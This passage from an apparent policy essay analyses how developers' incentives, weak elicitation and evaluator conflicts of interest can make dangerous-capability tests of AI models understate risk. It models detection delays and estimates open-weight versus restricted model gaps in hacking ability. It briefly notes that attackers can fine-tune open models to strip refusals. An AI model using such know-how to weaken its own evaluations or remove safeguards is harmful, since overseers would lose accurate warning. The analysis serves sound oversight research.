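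"Imminent" is a demanding condition, so a government working under Anthropic's draft probably could not have acted solely on OpenAI's August statement about Astra. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the draft would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic defended its proposals as sensible but said after the criticism that it would revise the draft.

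### Who gains from weak tests

If a developer's duties begin only when a test reveals a dangerous ability, a better test can cost it a great deal. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the ability, and *q* the chance that testing finds it if so. Let *C* be the cost of testing, *S* the cost of the safeguards and delays that follow a discovery, and *H* the loss the developer itself would suffer if it missed the ability. Then

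expected cost = *C* + *p* × *q* × *S* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *H*

Suppose *p* is 50%, *S* is $200 million and *H* is $50 million. A weak test costs $5 million and finds the ability 40% of the time, while a strong one costs $10 million and finds it 90% of the time. The developer's expected cost is $60 million with the weak test and $102.5 million with the strong one. If *H* rises to $400 million, the expected cost is $165 million with the weak test and $120 million with the strong one.

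Thorough testing pays only if *H* exceeds *S* by enough to cover the extra cost of the test. Most of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic falls on other people, so *H* can be far smaller than the total damage. SAFE would raise *H* by making developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. California's fine of $1 million would barely affect the calculation. But *H* also includes losing customers, reputation and worried staff, which may help explain why some companies have taken costly precautions voluntarily.

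Requiring developers to prove that a model lacks an ability doesn't by itself remove their incentive to use weak tests. If failing a test counts as proof, the weakest test is still the easiest way to meet the requirement. The rule works only if the regulator ignores failures that come without evidence of a serious effort to elicit the ability. A positive control of the kind Kaur proposes would be good evidence.

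Requiring strict proof could favour large firms. If full testing costs $10 million, that is 2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.02% for one with $50 billion. Repeated attempts are a small part of the cost. The median run on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 299 attempts would cost about $50,000 and 2,995 about $500,000. Skilled testers, trials with human volunteers and delayed sales cost far more.

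Lawmakers have mostly dealt with this by exempting smaller companies or asking less of them. California and New York apply their main duties only to developers above the revenue limit, and the European Code lets small firms submit less detailed reports. But a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, and SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

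Proving that a model lacks a capability would be hardest for developers of open-weight models, whatever their size, because they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

### Making a failed test count for more

Outside testers have less to gain from a favorable result, but their incentives also depend on who chooses and pays them. The European Code requires qualified external evaluators for most new models. It recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations and, where appropriate, access to a version with the fewest safeguards. A developer that searches early and finds no suitable evaluator can go ahead without one but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

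Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Illinois has a similar rule for auditors and also bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer that dislikes a strict evaluator's report could hire a more lenient one next time. Government evaluators, as in SAFE, don't depend on repeat business, but they would still need enough skill and computing power to elicit as much capability from a model as the company's own staff could.

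Regulators can also require developers to disclose how hard they tried to elicit a model's capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' published reports with the European rule on elicitation. Its entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentions flexible token limits in hacking tests and results for five attempts in some weapons tests. To support an upper bound, a developer would also need to specify the attacker it has in mind, describe the scaffold and any fine-tuning, and give the result of a positive control. AISI's elicitation protocol already provides a format for reporting much of this.

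Safety margins help when the likely error is small. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 12% below the threshold on viral shells and at least 40% below it on coronaviruses. A rule requiring scores at least 20% below the threshold would have cleared the model on coronaviruses but not on viral shells. But no reasonable margin would have covered the mistake in Meta's hacking tests, because a margin can't make up for poor elicitation.

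Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their safety claims and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, they list three:

- The testers have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail the dangerous ones.
- The testers have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

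Claims about future models need more assumptions. One is that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for testers to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart propose stopping development if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge that the assumptions hold with very high probability.

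This addresses the incentive to test weakly, because a developer that made little effort could not justify its third assumption. But Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody currently knows how to justify full elicitation when the danger is a model acting on its own. If applied strictly, their rule would halt development of any high-risk system whose safety case relied on tests for that danger. People who consider the danger remote will find a halt excessive, but those who take it seriously may see halting development as the purpose of the rule.

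Declaring assumptions is useful even without the threat of a halt, because a reader who knows that a developer did no fine-tuning can discount its result. The European Code already requires part of this, since developers must explain their assumptions about how people will use a model and say when their justification would fail. But they give this information to the AI Office, and must publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

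### How much warning lower bounds give

Regulators who act only on demonstrated abilities will usually act late. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay. It places every danger on a single scale and assumes that a test can reveal a level the AI model has reached but never one above it. The regulator's estimate is the highest level that any test has revealed, so it is a lower bound.

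The quality of the tests at each level is their sensitivity, *r*. In the simplest case, *r* is the same at every level. If a model has passed the regulator's threshold by a distance *d*, the chance that the tests show it is

1 − e^(−*r* × *d*)

and the estimate falls short of the model's true level by 1/*r* on average, if the scale extends far enough below the model. To illustrate this, let one unit on the scale be a month of progress at the current speed.

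| Progress past the threshold | Chance of detection, *r* = 0.2 | Chance of detection, *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45% | 70% |
| 6 months | 70% | 91% |
| 12 months | 91% | 99% |

With the weaker tests, the estimate is five months of progress behind on average. Doubling their sensitivity halves the shortfall.

The formula also gives the safety margin a regulator would need. For a 95% chance of an alarm by the time a model reaches a truly dangerous level, the alarm threshold must be about 3/*r* below that level, which is 15 months of progress with the weaker tests and 7.5 months with the stronger ones. If progress became twice as fast, models would cross the same margin in half the time.

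Sensitivity is zero above the level of the hardest test. If that level is below the threshold, the tests never alert the regulator, however capable the model becomes. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend investing both in tests for severe dangers and in tests close to the current frontier. They warn that competition between developers can prevent investment in good tests or stop people from acting on the results.

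The model leaves out important complications. Real dangers don't fit on one scale, and hints or leaked answers can make an AI system appear to have an ability it lacks. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that the accuracy of a real set of tests will usually be hard to measure. The figures in the table are therefore illustrations, but the argument that weak tests give regulators less warning doesn't depend on them.

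### Gaps between countries and between open and closed models

Governments also want to know how far Chinese models are behind American ones, and how soon anyone will be able to download models with abilities that companies now restrict. Epoch AI estimated the second in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The two questions overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but they differ because some American developers also publish their weights.

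A gap in months is sensitive to unequal elicitation. If a poor scaffold halves one model's measured time horizon, it adds one doubling time to that model's apparent lag. AISI's token-capped tests imply doubling times of 67 to 91 days for hacking, so the added lag would be two to three months. A measured gap of six to seven months could then be a true gap of about three to five.

Giving both models the same scaffold doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it may suit one of them better. Ranking models without scaffolds, as Booz Allen did, doesn't guarantee one either. To show that America leads by at least six months, a tester should give the Chinese models the best elicitation available and the American models no more than that.

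Equal budgets can mean equal tokens or equal money. If an open model costs a tenth as much per attempt as another model, an attacker can make ten attempts for the price of one. A comparison with equal tokens would not show this advantage.

Safeguards can even reverse the ranking of models. Testers comparing ability should turn safeguards off for every model. An attacker, though, has to use American models with the safeguards they are sold with, but can fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals. Since Astra's standard safeguards block nearly all requests for proof-of-concept exploits, some attackers may get more help from an open model that is half a year behind.

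The same estimate can serve opposing policies. A large estimated gap between American and Chinese models helps American developers sell their models and lets supporters of chip export controls argue that the controls work. It also helps people who want to slow AI development, because they can argue that America has time to spare. A small gap helps Chinese developers and other suppliers of open models, and American companies that oppose regulation by arguing that it would let China overtake them. Government testers also have an interest in the result if their government has already committed to one of these policies.

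For defenders, the gap is the time they have to fix their software before attackers can download a model as capable as today's restricted ones. If Epoch AI's estimate holds for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model would match Astra's hacking ability in about March or April 2027. Defenders need a lower bound on how long they have, and therefore an upper bound on what open models can already do. Weak tests of open models would make it look as if defenders have more time than they do.
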